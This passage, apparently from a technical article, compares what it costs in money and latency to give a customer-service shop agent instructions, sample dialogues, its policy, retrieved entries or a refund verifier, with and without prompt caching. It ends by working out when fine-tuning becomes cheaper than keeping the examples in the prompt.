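Suppose a conversation with the shop's agent has ten turns, and in each the agent calls one tool and then replies, which takes 20 model calls in total. As before, the fixed part of the context is 5,000 tokens and each call adds 500, of which the model writes 150. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the conversation costs 42 cents without caching and 8.4 cents with it, before adding any of the guidance below.

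The policy has 200 entries of 100 tokens each. A similarity search adds three entries after each customer message. These entries stay in the history, so the model reads the first three 20 times and the last three twice. The verifier checks one refund, at the seventeenth call. It reads 2,000 tokens of instructions and relevant policy plus the 8,000 tokens of conversation so far, then writes 400 tokens.

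The delay estimates are rougher. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* reports measurements from the Claude 3.5 generation. With a 10,000-token prompt, the reply began after 1.6 seconds without caching and 1.1 seconds with it. With a 100,000-token prompt, it began after 11.5 and 2.4 seconds. Each additional 1,000 tokens therefore adds about 0.11 seconds without caching and 0.014 seconds with it. The estimates also assume that a search takes 0.1 seconds and that the verifier writes 80 tokens per second.

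| Addition | Tokens | Added cost without caching | Added cost with caching | Added delay without and with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction list | 400 on every call | 1.6 cents | 0.2 cents | 1 s, under 1 s |
| Ten sample dialogues | 10,000 on every call | 40 cents | 4.4 cents | 22 s, 4 s |
| Full policy | 20,000 on every call | 80 cents | 8.8 cents | 44 s, 8 s |
| Three retrieved entries | 300 new ones per turn | 6.6 cents | 1.1 cents | 5 s, 2 s |
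| Verifier | 10,000 read and 400 written, once | 2.4 cents | 2.4 cents | 7 s, 7 s |

With caching, the verifier costs more than retrieval instead of less, because its request begins with different text from the agent's and so can't use the agent's cache. The verifier also adds its whole delay just before the refund, while the other methods spread theirs over 20 calls. A check in ordinary code adds no tokens until it blocks something.

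Even the full policy costs little compared with a wrong refund. If refunds average $40, a verifier that costs 2.4 cents per refund covers its cost by stopping one wrong refund for about every 1,700 it checks.

### Assumptions that change the ranking

The costs depend on how busy the shop is, how quickly customers answer and where the harness puts the retrieved text. This table gives the added cost in cents, always with caching:

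| Situation | Instructions | Ten dialogues | Full policy | Retrieved entries | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.2 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Other conversations keep the fixed text in the cache | 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Customer takes over five minutes to answer every time | 1.0 | 26 | 52 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Harness puts retrieved entries before the conversation | 0.2 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 10.5 | 2.4 |

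In a busy shop, the sample dialogues are already in the cache when a new customer writes, so they cost about as much as the verifier. When customers reply slowly, a five-minute cache expires before every turn, and the dialogues cost six times as much as in the first row. OpenAI's 30-minute cache lifetime would avoid most of this extra cost. Programmers often pause this long too. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent traffic, found that cache misses rose mainly after five idle minutes, and estimates that misses after human thinking time make up 12.8% of total cost.

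Retrieval varies the most in cost. Placing three short entries before the conversation each turn costs more than sending the whole policy, because the model must reprocess the history whenever the selection changes. Without caching, this placement would be cheaper than adding the entries to the conversation, at 1.2 cents instead of 6.6, because the harness replaces old entries instead of letting them accumulate.

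Retrieval also loses its cost advantage when the policy is short or the retrieved entries are long. At the prices in the main example, a policy of up to about 2,400 tokens costs less to include in full. The median public skill in the collection Kang and colleagues studied has 1,583 tokens. Adding three new texts of that length per turn would cost 17 cents with caching, almost twice as much as including the shop's whole policy.

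If a language model selects which text to include, its calls can use more tokens than they save. Marcovitz measured 69,000 tokens per turn for Parlant's matcher, so ten turns at that rate would use 690,000. Without caching, that would cost $1.38 on Sonnet 5.5 or 7 cents on Haiku 5.5, so a developer would want a small model for matching.

The verifier could be cheaper if its request began with the agent's entire context and ended with the checking instructions. *MORTIS* (2026), which manages caches for programs that make several related model calls, recommends putting shared text first for this purpose. The check would then cost about 0.9 cents, but only if the verifier used the same model, tools and system prompt as the agent. That setup is close to having the agent review itself, which worked somewhat less well than a separate checker in PolicyGuard's tests.

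### Formatting, extra work and labour

Eliav wrote the same facts in four formats and found that prose took 22% more tokens than plain text, markdown 26% more and tables 37% more. If the shop's 20,000-token policy were in plain text, turning it into tables would add about 3 cents per conversation with caching, more than the verifier costs. But Eliav's facts were short lines of names and numbers, such as a star's width. A policy already written in full sentences probably wouldn't grow as much in markdown, which would add only headings and bullet points.

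Guidance can also change how much work the agent does, and any extra work can cost more than reading the guidance. The developer-written context files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested averaged about 850 tokens, using the rough guide of 0.75 words per token in Anthropic's *Pricing*. On tasks from the lesser-known projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 40.7 steps and $1.15 per task without a file, and 45.3 steps and $1.30 with one. At that model's cache prices, reading 850 tokens on 45 calls costs about 1.5 cents. If caching worked as intended, roughly nine tenths of the 15-cent increase therefore came from additional searching and testing.

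People's time may cost more than either. If writing and checking a sample dialogue takes half an hour at $40 an hour, ten dialogues cost $200, as much as including them in 4,500 conversations with caching. Gupta's agent avoided this expense by producing its own examples. Dialogues also take longer to update than instructions. When the refund period changes, the shop edits one number in an instruction but has to reread every dialogue in which an agent refuses a late refund.

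### Guidance that shortens the run

Good guidance can make up for the tokens it adds by reducing the number of calls. Each avoided call saves its output, the processing of the whole context, and the text it would have added to later calls. The shop's 400-token instruction list makes up for its added tokens if it saves one call out of 20. Even with caching, the ten dialogues would have to cut the conversation from 20 calls to 11 to do the same.

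A reduction of that size is possible. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, two well-chosen trajectories nearly halved the number of steps compared with no examples. But their trajectories were much longer than the shop's dialogues, and using two instead of one raised the average cost per task by 40% even though the agent took fewer steps. By contrast, the skills that Kang and colleagues retrieved for Terminal-Bench tasks lowered the total cost.

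### When fine-tuning costs less

A developer can also train the model on the examples once and then leave them out of the context. This saves the cost of reading them, but providers may charge more for every token a fine-tuned model handles. Assuming the model behaves equally well either way, repeated examples become more expensive than fine-tuning after *Q* conversations, where

$$Q = \frac{T}{p\,\big[\,S\,(w+(N-1)r) - (f-1)\,B\,\big]}$$

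Here *T* is the cost of training, *p* the price of an ordinary input token, *f* the ratio of the fine-tuned model's prices to the original's, and *B* the cost of the rest of the conversation, counted in ordinary input tokens. If the bracketed term is zero or negative, fine-tuning never pays off.

When OpenAI introduced caching for GPT-4o, the fine-tuned version cost 1.5 times as much as the original, and cached tokens cost half the normal price. Suppose the shop trains three times over on 500 dialogues of 1,000 tokens each. At $25 per million tokens, the rate OpenAI now lists for GPT-4.1, training costs $37.50. With the GPT-4o prices, keeping the ten dialogues in the context would become more expensive than fine-tuning after about 320 conversations.

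Cheaper cache reads have changed this result. With *r* = 0.05 and the same surcharge, the ten dialogues cost as much per conversation as 22,000 ordinary tokens, while the surcharge on everything else costs as much as about 21,100. Fine-tuning would therefore save the price of only about 900 tokens per conversation. Recovering the $37.50 would take around 20,000 conversations, and a shop with fewer or shorter examples would never recover it.

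OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing users can train models only for the coming months. A shop could still fine-tune a model with open weights and pay no surcharge. If hosting cost the same as a provider's API, training would pay for itself after about 850 conversations. But fine-tuning would also need 490 more dialogues than the prompt does. At $20 each, these would raise the break-even point to more than 220,000 conversations.
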